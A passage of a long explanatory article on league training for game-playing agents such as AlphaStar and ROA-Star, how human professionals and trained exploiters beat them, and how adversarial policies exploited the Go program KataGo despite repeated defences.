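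The new exploiters also wasted less training when they restarted. An exploiter could resume from an old copy of itself that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the current main agent, rather than always returning to its supervised agent. If several copies qualified, it used the one closest to 50%, and if none did, it returned to the supervised agent.

The researchers also wrote six rules for important situations, such as preparing air defences after seeing an aircraft, and trained the main agent to follow them. Late in training, they added a penalty for behaving differently from a copy of the agent from about 12 hours earlier, which was a better guide than the weak supervised agent.

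The final system trained for 57 days. It won all 24 games against two Master players, the rank below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. Two of these four players did not normally play Zerg, and the agent did not have to use a camera, so the results are not directly comparable with AlphaStar's.

In week-long experiments, the varied exploiters used many more kinds of units, buildings and upgrades than the exploiters in the copied AlphaStar league. The main agents trained with them also did clearly better in relative population performance (RPP), which compares two groups of players when each side picks its best mixture. The league as a whole gained only slightly on this measure. The largest improvement came at the end, with the penalty based on the agent's own earlier copy, so the main agent needed a way to learn quickly from better opponents, as well as the opponents themselves.

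The main agent's responses to lurkers and mutalisks may be due as much to the six handwritten rules as to the exploiters. Against lurkers, which attack from underground, it built more overseers, which can detect them, and against mutalisks, which fly, it built large numbers of hydralisks, which can shoot into the air. The rules included making overseers after seeing lurkers and preparing hydralisks or aircraft after seeing enemy aircraft.

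Han and colleagues also examined AlphaStar's own games against humans. In every Zerg-against-Zerg game, it used the same four types of combat and support units: roaches, zerglings, ravagers and queens. That could be a sound choice, since a good player doesn't need to build every type. But the full-size league also ended with a narrow style in the matchup where the smaller league got stuck, so limited hardware may not have been the only reason the smaller league got stuck.

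### Giving exploiters a particular strategy to try

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, from another team at Tencent, describes a more direct remedy. The team rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Protoss against Protoss on one map and found that the exploiters gradually became less able to beat the main agent. They suspected that unguided exploration became less and less likely to find a strategy that could beat such a strong opponent.

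Their new system, ROA-Star, gave its exploiters a goal. The researchers grouped the strategies from about 121,000 human replays by similarity of build order and selected 193 values of z across the groups. For each z, they tracked how often the main agent won when it had to follow that strategy, and how closely its actual build order matched the one in z. They needed both figures to distinguish a bad strategy from one the agent could not carry out.

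The first new type, the exploitative exploiter, looks for weaknesses in the details of familiar play:

1. It takes a z from the top 10% by the main agent's win rate.
2. It copies the current main agent's network, so it starts at full strength.
3. It practises that one strategy until its next restart, while the main agent has to divide its time among all 193.

This exploiter uses none of its training to catch up with the main agent. It may instead learn, for example, to attack a little earlier or to control a particular fight better than the main agent can.

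The second type, the explorative exploiter, looks for neglected strategies:

1. It takes a z from the 15% that the main agent follows least accurately.
2. It starts from the supervised agent, which has not specialised in the main agent's favourite plans.
3. It gains reward for each item it builds in the right order, up to its first mistake.
4. At that mistake, an additional training signal makes it more likely to build the correct item next time.

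The last two steps fix a flaw in AlphaStar's reward for following z. One of the neglected build orders has 20 items. The eleventh is a Dark Shrine, which lets a Protoss player make dark templars, units that are invisible to most others, and two dark templars come later in the list. An agent that leaves out the shrine and both templars still matches the other 17 items, so its edit distance is only 3, and it earns most of the reward without trying the dark templar attack. Under the new reward, it gets credit for the first ten items and nothing more until it builds the Dark Shrine.

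The researchers tested six neglected strategies after 400 million training steps, the most that a main exploiter in their league could train between restarts. They measured how often the agent built the last item correctly after getting everything before it right. The rate was 0 for all six strategies with AlphaStar's reward, and between 50% and 80% with the new method. An exploiter using AlphaStar's reward would have reached its training limit without really testing whether any of these strategies could win.

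In ROA-Star, an exploiter took the explorative role after 50% of its restarts and the exploitative role after 30%. After the other 20%, it had no assigned strategy, as in AlphaStar, so it could still look for attacks outside the list of strategies.

### Results against a copy of AlphaStar

The team trained ROA-Star and its copy of AlphaStar for ten days each on the same amount of hardware, then had every pair of players from the two leagues play 100 games. The worst-case figure below is the main agent's win rate against whichever of these opponents did best against it.

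| | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's worst-case win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| RPP of the league | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The copy of AlphaStar won 70% of its games overall but lost 99% of its games against one opponent, so its good average hid a serious weakness. Ignoring draws, its exploitability was at least 0.98. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.12 for ROA-Star, but this may overstate how exploitable it was even by the opponents in this test. An evenly matched opponent often wins 56 of 100 games by luck, which would also give 0.12, and the worst of several hundred results probably reflects some bad luck.

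The RPP figures suggest that ROA-Star's greater strength only partly explains the main agent's losses. The AlphaStar league's best mixture of players could win 22% of its games against any player in the ROA-Star league. If the opponent that beat the main agent 99% of the time came from the ROA-Star league, the main agent was far easier to exploit than its league as a whole. If it came from the main agent's own league, training had exposed a weakness without fixing it.

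ROA-Star's exploiters were also more varied. The team had exploiters from both leagues play a common opponent, described each by what it built, and calculated a diversity score for each league's exploiters. The score is the determinant of the table of similarities between exploiters. For two exploiters with similarity s, this is 1 − s², which is close to 0 if they are near-duplicates and close to 1 if they have little in common. AlphaStar's exploiters scored 0.002 and ROA-Star's scored 0.229. Because the score is based on units and technologies, it would not distinguish between exploiters that build the same army but use it differently.

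ROA-Star also changed the main agent. A separately trained part of its network estimated what the opponent was building out of sight, and the agent earned a reward for scouting that made these estimates more accurate. The researchers therefore trained partial versions for five days each. If the bars in their chart follow the order of its legend, the worst-case win rates were as follows:

| Version | Worst-case win rate |
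|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
| With opponent modelling only | 19% |
| With exploiters that follow randomly chosen z | 12% |
| With both new types of exploiter | 21% |
| Full ROA-Star | 50% |

Even randomly chosen strategies seem to help, which fits the idea that AlphaStar's exploiters lacked guidance. Choosing strategies based on the main agent's record helps more. In a separate comparison of ratings, explorative exploiters alone did better than random choice, and adding exploitative ones helped further.

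On this reading, the new exploiters add 15 points and opponent modelling adds 13, but together they add 44. A natural explanation is that an exploiter can teach the main agent how to stop an attack, but the agent can use the defence only if it sees the attack coming in time. In the five-strategy game, G always gave up a little to guard against C. An agent that scouts well can avoid much of that loss by defending only when it has to.

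The size of this effect is uncertain because the test pool contained main agents from all the versions. The weaker versions had to play ROA-Star's agents, while ROA-Star's final agent faced only weaker rivals and its own earlier copies. Some of the jump to 50% could therefore come from the final agent being the best player in the pool. The team also seems to have trained each version only once.

Comparisons with the real AlphaStar require more caution. ROA-Star's designers built and trained the baseline themselves, for one race on one map. Its main agent processed about 9.5 billion steps in ten days, 5% of the number AlphaStar's main agents had processed by the end of their training. The 1% worst case therefore comes from an agent with much less training than the one that played on the public server.

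The exploiters probably declined in the original league too. After ten days, the copied league's main agent had trained for about 24 times as many steps as an exploiter could between restarts. The original league reached that ratio around day 22, halfway through its training, and the ratio had roughly doubled by the end.

ROA-Star searches a considerably wider range of strategies, but mostly ones that humans have played. Its goals come from 193 human strategies, and its explorative exploiters are good at recovering those the main agent has neglected. A strategy absent from the replays could come only from the unguided exploiters, or by accident from an exploiter pursuing a different goal.

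### Branching agents and faster exploiters

Other researchers have diversified the main agents instead. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that StarCraft Commander, a program from 2021, branched off new main agents to learn specified strategies. A branched agent keeps all its parent's skill, so it doesn't have to regain that skill starting from the supervised agent. But someone still has to specify the strategy. The program played at about the level of professionals, though without AlphaStar's limits on how fast it could act.

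Another approach is to make each exploiter learn faster. An exploiter normally gets its reward only at the end of a game, and then has to work out which of its many actions helped. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, give it an additional reward after each action, based on the main agent's own estimate of its prospects:

reward = result of the game − αγ × max over actions a of Q(s, a)

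Here s is the situation that follows the exploiter's action, and Q(s, a) is the main agent's estimate of how well it will do if it then takes action a. The second term applies only until the game ends. The number γ slightly discounts the future, and α sets how much weight the main agent's estimate gets. If an action lowers that estimate, the exploiter immediately gets a better reward.

Bairamian and colleagues tested this in Ubisoft's sword-fighting game *For Honor*. An exploiter succeeded if it won 85% of its duels against a frozen main agent. In 100 hours, the new method produced 16 successful exploiters and the ordinary method produced 13. The researchers also trained main agents for 24 hours against different kinds of exploiter, then compared the best ones in duels. The agent trained against the new kind won 80% of 1,000 duels against the agent trained against ordinary exploiters. It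 won at least 66% against each of two other agents, which had trained against exploiters with handmade rewards.

This helps an exploiter make better use of its budget, but the main agent's estimates are least reliable in its blind spots. An agent that has never lost to hidden cannons is unlikely to lower its estimate when a worker starts building them, so the exploiter gets little extra reward for continuing. The researchers acknowledge that the estimates are inaccurate and set α to only 0.01 in *For Honor*. In a Connect 4 test, the opponent judged positions by looking only three moves ahead. An exploiter that relied entirely on those judgements lost most of its games, while one that gave them a weight of 0.01 learned faster than one that didn't use them.

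## How human players beat AlphaStar

Human opponents can find weaknesses that exploiters miss. They keep their skills between attempts, may know strategies that no league agent ever tried, and can work out why a plan failed before trying it again. AlphaStar played humans in an anonymous test on the public server and in a few arranged matches with professionals. It lost games in both, but most of the evidence about how it lost is limited.

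### The anonymous test

Battle.net, the online service for StarCraft II, gives each player a rating and picks opponents of similar strength. Players on the European server could opt in to DeepMind's experiment, and most did. They knew they might face AlphaStar but not in which games, because it played under anonymous account names. AlphaStar also received no information about its opponents' identities. It played on only four of the seven official maps because Blizzard, the game's publisher, had replaced the other three shortly before the test and DeepMind did not retrain AlphaStar on the new ones.

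Vinyals and colleagues tested the supervised agents, the main agents from day 27 of league training, and the final ones from day 44. Each day 27 agent played 60 games, and DeepMind stopped this run while the ratings were still rising because players had identified the accounts after 50 games. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* (2019), players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and in the replays they saw actions that a human could hardly perform. For the final test, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts.

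Each final agent played 30 games. The last three columns show its wins against opponents of each race.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Wins | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

The Terran agent has a higher rating than the Zerg agent despite the same number of wins because it met stronger opponents. The researchers calculated the ratings with a formula from Blizzard, in which a player rated r beats a player rated r′ with probability of about

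Φ((r − r′)/568)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. To check their method, they applied it to the last 200 games of Dario "TLO" Wünsch, one of the two professionals AlphaStar had beaten in December 2018, and got 6,334. Battle.net's own figure was 6,336. By this formula, Wünsch would win about 54% of games against an opponent with the Protoss agent's rating.

AlphaStar lost 29 of its 90 final games. The samples are small, so a record of 18 wins in 30 games is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 41% to 77%, and win rates for single match-ups are even less certain.

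Vinyals and colleagues state that the test conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". The rating calculation assumes that exploitation does not happen, since it treats the games as independent results from a player of constant strength. This assumption is reasonable when opponents do not recognise AlphaStar, but it would be wrong for someone who knew the account, had studied the replays and was trying an attack for the fifth time.

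An agent's rating may not fall much even if one attack always beats it. If one opponent in twenty starts using such an attack, a win rate of 83% falls to 79%, which lowers the rating by about 90 points.

The results are slightly reassuring. AlphaStar's win rates against weaker and stronger opponents closely followed the formula, as did those of human players above 6,000. If weaker players had commonly known a trick that beat AlphaStar, they should have won more often than the formula predicted. But the test was anonymous so that players would not have the chance to discover and share such a trick.

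### The cannon rush

The best-known claim about AlphaStar's losses comes from *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, the paper that introduced the rival project ROA-Star. It cites the replays that DeepMind published and reports that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. It attributes the losses to AlphaStar seldom scouting effectively and so not knowing what its opponent was doing. These claims appear in two footnotes, which do not identify a replay, count the losses or specify which version of AlphaStar was playing. ROA-Star's designers also submitted a video of AlphaStar losing to a cannon rush on Battle.net, so there seems to have been at least one such game.

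The version matters because DeepMind published all 360 games that AlphaStar played online, and the final agents played only 90 of them. The supervised agents were too weak for Battle.net to match them regularly with Grandmasters, so the losses were probably by the midpoint or final agents. A midpoint agent had 17 more days of league training in which it could have learned a better defence.

The footnote about scouting refers to games of Protoss against Protoss. The final Protoss agent played 14 of these and lost three. Nobody has established that any of the losses was to a cannon rush, and even if all three were, they would be a very small sample. A perfect record would also have been weak evidence that the agent could beat cannon rushes, because if one Protoss player in twenty opens with one, there is about an even chance of meeting none in 14 games.

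The claim is still surprising, because the cannon rush was one of the 17 validation strategies and the final agents beat most of those. Vinyals and colleagues do not report a separate result for it, but AlphaStar could have beaten the trained version of the cannon rush and still lost to a human player's.

The simplest explanation is chance. Suppose AlphaStar stopped the trained cannon rush 80% of the time, which would have passed the test easily. In three games against humans who cannon rushed equally well, it would have a 49% chance of losing at least once. A single loss therefore does not show that the attack works reliably.

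The human attack may also have differed from the validation agent's. The validation agent followed a fixed z, but two players with the same build order can hide the worker in different places, put the cannons at different angles to the base, and react differently when the defender attacks the first cannon. The validation agent had learned its own way of doing these things, so a defence that stopped it might fail against a cannon behind a different row of buildings.

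A human can also change the plan partway through a rush. If the defender fights with too many workers, a good player may stop building cannons, keep the defender busy and expand his economy. An agent that has learned to survive the rush can still lose the longer game that follows.

### The loss to Komincz

AlphaStar's ten wins against Wünsch and Komincz in December 2018 showed little sign of these problems. Wünsch was at a disadvantage because he normally played Zerg and these matches were Protoss against Protoss. He had prepared with about a hundred games as Protoss and, according to Synced (2019), estimated that his Protoss was below professional level. Komincz specialised in Protoss, and the agents he faced had trained for another week, according to a timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

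On 24 January 2019, when DeepMind announced these results, Komincz played one more game, this time live, against the new prototype that used a camera. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft website, put the prototype's estimated rating at over 7,000, well above that of any agent in the later Battle.net test.

The prototype built a large army of Stalkers, mobile Protoss units that shoot from a distance. Komincz scouted carefully, saw the army coming and built Immortals, slower and sturdier units that are especially good against Stalkers. According to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss*, the agent started better but then made blunders that Komincz could use. AI Impacts attributes the loss to a "blatant failure" to manage its units sensibly, which Komincz found a way to exploit.

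Komincz had several advantages that an anonymous opponent on Battle.net lacked. He knew he was playing AlphaStar, and after playing five games against related agents in December, he had a month to think about them. Each of those games was against a different agent, so what he learned about one might not have applied to the next.

The camera may also have hurt the agent. Vinyals and colleagues separately tested supervised agents against StarCraft II's built-in "elite" opponent, and the agents won 96% of games without a camera and 87% with one. It is therefore hard to tell from one game whether Komincz had found a flaw in how the agent learned strategy in the league or whether this prototype had not learned to use its camera well.

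DeepMind also brought AlphaStar to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, in November 2019. Mamiit, in *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*, describes computers where visitors could play against it but gives no results. AlphaStar's reported match there against Joona "Serral" Sotala, a former world champion, is poorly documented. In a forum thread opened by franzji (2019), users relay posts by Wünsch saying that AlphaStar won 4–1. They add that Sotala couldn't use his own equipment or set up his usual keyboard shortcuts, and they disagree about which races the two sides played. If the score is right, it suggests that AlphaStar could beat one of the best players in the world under favourable conditions, but it is weak evidence about how exploitable AlphaStar was.

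### Mechanics and judgement

Many StarCraft players concluded that AlphaStar won through mechanics, meaning fast and precise control of units, and was weaker at strategy. In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, Irpan called this the rough consensus after the *Nature* paper came out, though he had not yet read the paper. He had predicted in July 2019 that AlphaStar would beat everyone in blind games, and he accepted that he had been wrong.

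Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, then Britain's top player, thought AlphaStar often failed to make the most efficient strategic decisions. Another professional, Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha, was impressed but pointed to a game it lost to an unorthodox all-aircraft army. One user in franzji's thread wrote that opponents could lure AlphaStar into the same trap repeatedly, and recommended the longest published game between its Terran agent and a Zerg player as an example. An anonymous forum post is weak evidence, but anyone with StarCraft II can check the public replay.

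If this criticism is right, opponents could exploit AlphaStar's poor planning. Good control can earn such an agent a high rating, but an opponent who knows its plans can avoid evenly matched fights, where control decides the result, and win by building the right units or attacking in several places at once.

DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed to make the comparison fairer. The final Protoss agent averaged 187 effective actions per minute, a count that leaves out redundant clicks, compared with 165 for its human opponents. Its fastest bursts reached 587, compared with 1,814 for theirs. But a program can place every action with a precision that humans cannot match. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that humans and programs are hard to compare and that there is no agreement on what would make a real-time match between them fair. Liu (2021) returned to the question of fairness in *Rethinking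 of AlphaStar* after building a reproduction of the program.

An experiment in the *Nature* paper suggests that AlphaStar's strength did not come mainly from raw speed, at least against other agents. When the researchers halved the number of actions an agent could take, its Elo rating in their small test league fell only from 1,540 to 1,536, and when they cut the number to a quarter, it fell to 1,419. The experiment did not make the agent's clicks less precise, so precision could still account for much of AlphaStar's advantage over humans.

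Irpan did not regard winning through superior execution as a defect. In chess and Go, a program can beat humans only by finding better moves, but in StarCraft it can also win by executing slightly worse moves very well, and a program rewarded for winning will use whichever method is available.

Some professionals were more positive about AlphaStar's decisions. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, who had advised DeepMind, called its play "unimaginably unusual" and said it made him wonder how much of the game professionals had really explored. Wünsch also worked with DeepMind and co-wrote the *Nature* paper. According to one viewer's summary of an interview at BlizzCon, he found that AlphaStar had become more patient, and that it played more strategically when its mechanical abilities were weaker. In his statement for the paper, he described its control as excellent but not superhuman. He also noticed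 that the camera version did not always catch everything when he did several things at once, which made it feel more human to him. This suggests that doing several things at once may help a player beat it.

Dave Churchill, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told *Scientific American* that AlphaStar was the strongest program for any StarCraft game so far, but that it remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen.

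### Twenty games against the same agent

AlphaStar's networks stopped learning before the test on Battle.net, and they received information only from the game in progress. An agent that lost to a cannon rush would therefore be no better prepared for one in its next game. Its choices varied somewhat from game to game, but the probabilities behind them stayed the same. A human opponent can remember what worked against it and do it again.

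This makes repeated play a much harder test than a ladder. Suppose there are twenty plans, and an agent always loses to one of them but wins 80% of games against each of the others. If strangers on a ladder use all twenty equally often, the agent wins 76% of its games. Suppose instead that one person plays the agent twenty times, trying a new plan each game until he finds the one that always wins. He recognises it immediately and uses it in every remaining game, all of which the agent loses. On average he tries 9.5 other plans first, so the agent wins 7.6 of the twenty games, or 38%.

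A ladder rating reflects AlphaStar's average performance against whatever strategies its opponents happen to use. A determined player instead searches for the strategy that does best against AlphaStar, and exploitability is defined by how well that strategy does. A main exploiter performs the same search during league training, but the human player has only a few games to do it in.

DeepMind did not publish a test in which the same professionals played the final AlphaStar repeatedly, but ROA-Star's designers ran one on their own agent. They invited three leading Protoss professionals, Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, to play it 20 times each on one map, in two sessions of ten games a week apart. The team encouraged the players to look for weaknesses and let them watch replays during the breaks.

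| Opponent | World ranking among Protoss players | ROA-Star's wins | ROA-Star's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10 | 10 |

Jieshi and MacSed had chosen to be paid 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss, while Cyan took a flat fee of 100 yuan per game. So at least two of the three had a direct financial reason to exploit the agent.

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that ROA-Star's win rate dropped as the professionals learned more about it and tried more strategies. It was ahead of all three after five games against each, so it won at least 9 of those 15 games (60%) and at most 23 of the other 45 (51%). With so few games, luck could explain a gap of that size, but people learning to play against a fixed opponent would also be expected to produce a decline.

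The team concluded from the final scores that nobody had found a strategy that could beat ROA-Star continuously. That may well be true, but the scores don't prove it, because an agent that won its first ten games and lost its last ten would also finish 10–10. Results from the end of the series matter more than the total. ROA-Star won at most 14 of its last 30 games against Jieshi and MacSed combined, which suggests that the two professionals had drawn level or edged ahead but had not found a strategy that beat it consistently.

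The team also arranged two best-of-three matches with herO, then ranked second in the world among Protoss players. ROA-Star won the first 2–0 and lost the second 2–1. These results fit the same pattern but add only five games.

ROA-Star defended against a cannon rush clearly better than the AlphaStar agent in the team's video did. When one of the professionals tried the rush, ROA-Star scouted it and stopped it.

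### Why AlphaStar lost

AlphaStar can lose a game for several reasons, and each would call for a different improvement to the league. The table lists the main reasons and the kind of evidence that would identify each.

| Cause | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar never met the strategy in training | No player in the league used it |
| AlphaStar met the strategy but did not learn to beat it | League players that use it still beat the final agent |
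| AlphaStar learned to beat only one form of it | The agent beats those league players but keeps losing to a variant |
| AlphaStar did not scout it | The same agent wins when it knows what is coming |
| The opponent adapted between games | The agent's results against the same person get worse |

These causes can overlap. For example, an agent may fail to scout for cannons because its opponents in training always placed them where it would see them without scouting. Some losses have none of these causes, because a strong opponent sometimes plays better.

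AlphaStar was probably not completely unfamiliar with the cannon rush, since its training drew so much on human games. It also seems unlikely that it had met the attack in the league without learning to beat it, because late main agents consistently beat older players, including exploiters. The remaining explanations for the loss are a variant that the league had not covered, a failure to scout, or bad luck. The replays might show whether AlphaStar saw the cannons in time, but not what it had practised against.

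The ROA-Star paper favours scouting as the explanation, and an experiment gives this some support. It compared two copies of AlphaStar, each trained for five days, one of them with ROA-Star's opponent modelling and scouting reward. Both then played four agents that each followed a fixed strategy. The additions raised the win rate from 22% to 52% against a strategy built around Stalkers, and by 6 to 10 points against each of the other three. The copy with the additions also more often changed its early buildings to suit its opponent.

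So an agent trained this way can lose many games because it lacks information about its opponent. But the cannon rush was not one of the four strategies, and the copies had far less training than the AlphaStar that played on Battle.net. Poor scouting is therefore a plausible cause of AlphaStar's losses on Battle.net, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused any particular loss.

Komincz seems to have won through a combination of good scouting, preparation against earlier versions of the agent, and the agent's poor handling of its army. Nobody has shown which of these decided the game. A wholly unfamiliar strategy is the least convincing explanation, because an agent trained only on Protoss against Protoss had almost certainly seen a large army of Stalkers fight Immortals before.

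The loss to aircraft that Sekha described is even harder to classify. DeepMind's validation strategies included early flying units as well as the cannon rush, but an army of only aircraft may be a different strategy that requires a different counter. Adaptation between games is well documented only for ROA-Star, and DeepMind did its best to prevent it on Battle.net.

More games would settle most of these questions. Someone could play the same cannon rush against the final Protoss agent a hundred times, then move the cannons, then show the agent the attack in advance, and compare the results. DeepMind released pseudocode for its training method and replays of its online games, which outsiders can use to study how AlphaStar lost. But the *Nature* paper does not list the trained agents among the released material, so outsiders cannot play new games against them.

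## Does training against exploiters produce an unexploitable agent?

A supporter of league training could accept that humans beat AlphaStar and blame the size of the league. With more hardware, stronger exploiters and a longer run, the remaining weaknesses might disappear. That hope depends on four premises:

1. An agent is unexploitable if even a best response gains nothing against it.
2. A trained exploiter approximates a best response.
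3. Training against an exploit repairs the weakness without opening another.
4. When exploiters stop succeeding, the agent's exploitability is low.

If all four are true, running a league until its exploiters fail produces an unexploitable agent. Vinyals and colleagues never claimed this much for AlphaStar, but anyone who treats its exploiters' failure as a sign of safety assumes something similar. Outsiders cannot train new exploiters against AlphaStar, so most of the evidence comes from other games, some of them small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

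### What counts as unexploitable

Premise 1 is true by definition, but the definition is demanding because it covers every possible opponent, including ones nobody is likely to find. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Each loses every game to its best response, so they are equally exploitable, although the first is much better at chess. The researchers suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the exploit.

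*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines a robust Go program partly as one for which attacks take a lot of computation to find and don't rely on blunders that a human would avoid. A defender of the league can adopt this weaker goal and claim only that, after training against exploiters, an agent's remaining weaknesses take a lot of computation to find. That would be useful, but it protects the agent only until somebody finds an attack, because others can then copy it from the game records.

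### How close a trained exploiter comes to a best response

A trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on exploitability. For an exploiter e and a fixed agent π,

exploitability(π) = u(e, π) + shortfall of e

where the shortfall is the amount by which e does worse than the best response. Playing games gives an estimate of the payoff but not of the shortfall.

Timbers and colleagues measured the shortfall in games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Their exploiter learns like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which trains a neural network to evaluate positions and searches ahead before each move. But it plays against one frozen agent instead of itself, and can look up that agent's probable replies during the search. The table shows the share of the exact exploitability that the exploiter found.

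| Game | Agent under attack | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, a small bluffing game | Plays at random | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | Trained by reinforcement learning | 97% |
| Leduc poker, a tiny form of poker | Plays at random | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained by reinforcement learning | 93% |
| Texas hold'em with a few bet sizes | Always folds | 100% |
| Texas hold'em with a few bet sizes | Always calls | 69% |
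| Texas hold'em with a few bet sizes | Plays at random | 99% |

Most of these results are good and support the premise. The exception is the result against the player who always calls. A human would quickly learn to bet heavily with good cards against this player and not to bluff, because it never folds or raises, but the exploiter missed almost a third of what it could have won. A handmade poker method found 99% of the possible winnings because it happens to assume that the opponent will always call. Against the random player, the same method found only 65%.

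An exploiter can therefore miss much of its target's exploitability even when the target is very simple, and how much it misses depends on the target. AlphaStar's exploiters had a harder task because their targets kept changing and the game was much larger.

The best defense of league training is that it doesn't need an exact best response, since any exploiter that wins most of its games has found a real weakness for the main agent to work on. This is a good reason to train against exploiters, but it doesn't make them a reliable measure of how exploitable the trained agent is.

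### Repairing a Go program

The most thorough test of whether training against an attack fixes the underlying weakness comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) targeted KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo learned mainly by self-play and plays far better than any human.

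"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an attacker trained against frozen copies of the Go program KataGo, starting with older and weaker ones. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its moves, but could not see the network's parameters. It soon learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

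The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while this could still lose it the game. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they trained another attacker against the repaired program, it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo was typically over 99% confident that it would win, sometimes until one move before the capture.

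This attack won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for it to play well beyond human level. Even with ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games (72%). Yet the attacker lost to amateurs. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The same attacker also won 97.3% of games against a version of KataGo without the passing rule, so the rule hadn't created the weakness to rings. It fixed one weakness and left another, much as a main agent that learns to stop cannon rushes may still lose to aircraft.

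KataGo's developer responded by starting some self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker trained against KataGo and then KataGo trained against the attacker. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was causing the vulnerability.

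The table combines the results from both groups. Each new attacker trained against the defence in its row.

| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | Ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Practice on ring positions, until May 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions, until December 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 65% |
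| Practice on ring positions, until December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, until May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Next attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Modified ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Training KataGo against particular attacks did stop those attacks. The December 2023 version never lost to the original ring attacker. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few percent of its games to all the earlier attackers in the series, which is how a main agent in AlphaStar's league is supposed to perform.

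The new attackers mostly won with other versions of the ring. Some made it longer or larger, and others left a different arrangement of stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues report that humans find these differences subtle and can defend against every version about equally well. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning the general principle. The gift attack worked differently. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and the rules then stopped it from recapturing.

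The defences made attacks harder. The attacker from outside the series used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program's training, but its win rate dropped from 81% to 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions instead of 512. Wang and colleagues also found that attacking a program that had practised against attackers took more computation for each percentage point of win rate. They think much more of this practice might make exploits take too much computation to find.

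An attack that takes a lot of computation to find can still be easy to use. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

### How far the Go results apply to StarCraft

Both players in Go can see the whole board, and they take turns. A perfect Go player therefore doesn't need to be unpredictable, and fixing a weakness doesn't have to make an agent worse at anything else. In StarCraft, fixing one weakness can create another. In the five-strategy game, an agent that always plays G is safe from C but loses 60% of its games to rock. The league can correct this by making the agent practise against rock again, but it can't correct a new weakness that no player in the league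 exploits.

In this respect, it should be easier to make an agent robust in Go than in StarCraft, so the failures in Go are a bad sign for StarCraft. Other differences favour AlphaStar. An attacker in StarCraft has to carry out its plan in real time, with precise control of its units, and may lose to a strong agent even if the plan is good. The Go attackers could also query their target's network, while AlphaStar's human opponents could only watch it play.

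The defences also differed, in that KataGo did not train in a league. In the nine-round experiment, each attacker started from the previous one, and all of them used some form of the ring. AlphaStar's main exploiters restarted from a network that imitated many human strategies, and its league exploiters faced a much wider range of opponents. Both groups of Go researchers suggest that training with a population of agents might do better, and Wang and colleagues mention AlphaStar's league, but neither group tested this approach.

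Tseng and colleagues attribute part of their failure to the amount of computation attacks require. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. If attackers took less computation to train, the defender could practise against many more of them and might learn the general principle. AlphaStar's league had a milder version of the same problem, since it used three times as much hardware for exploiters as for main agents.

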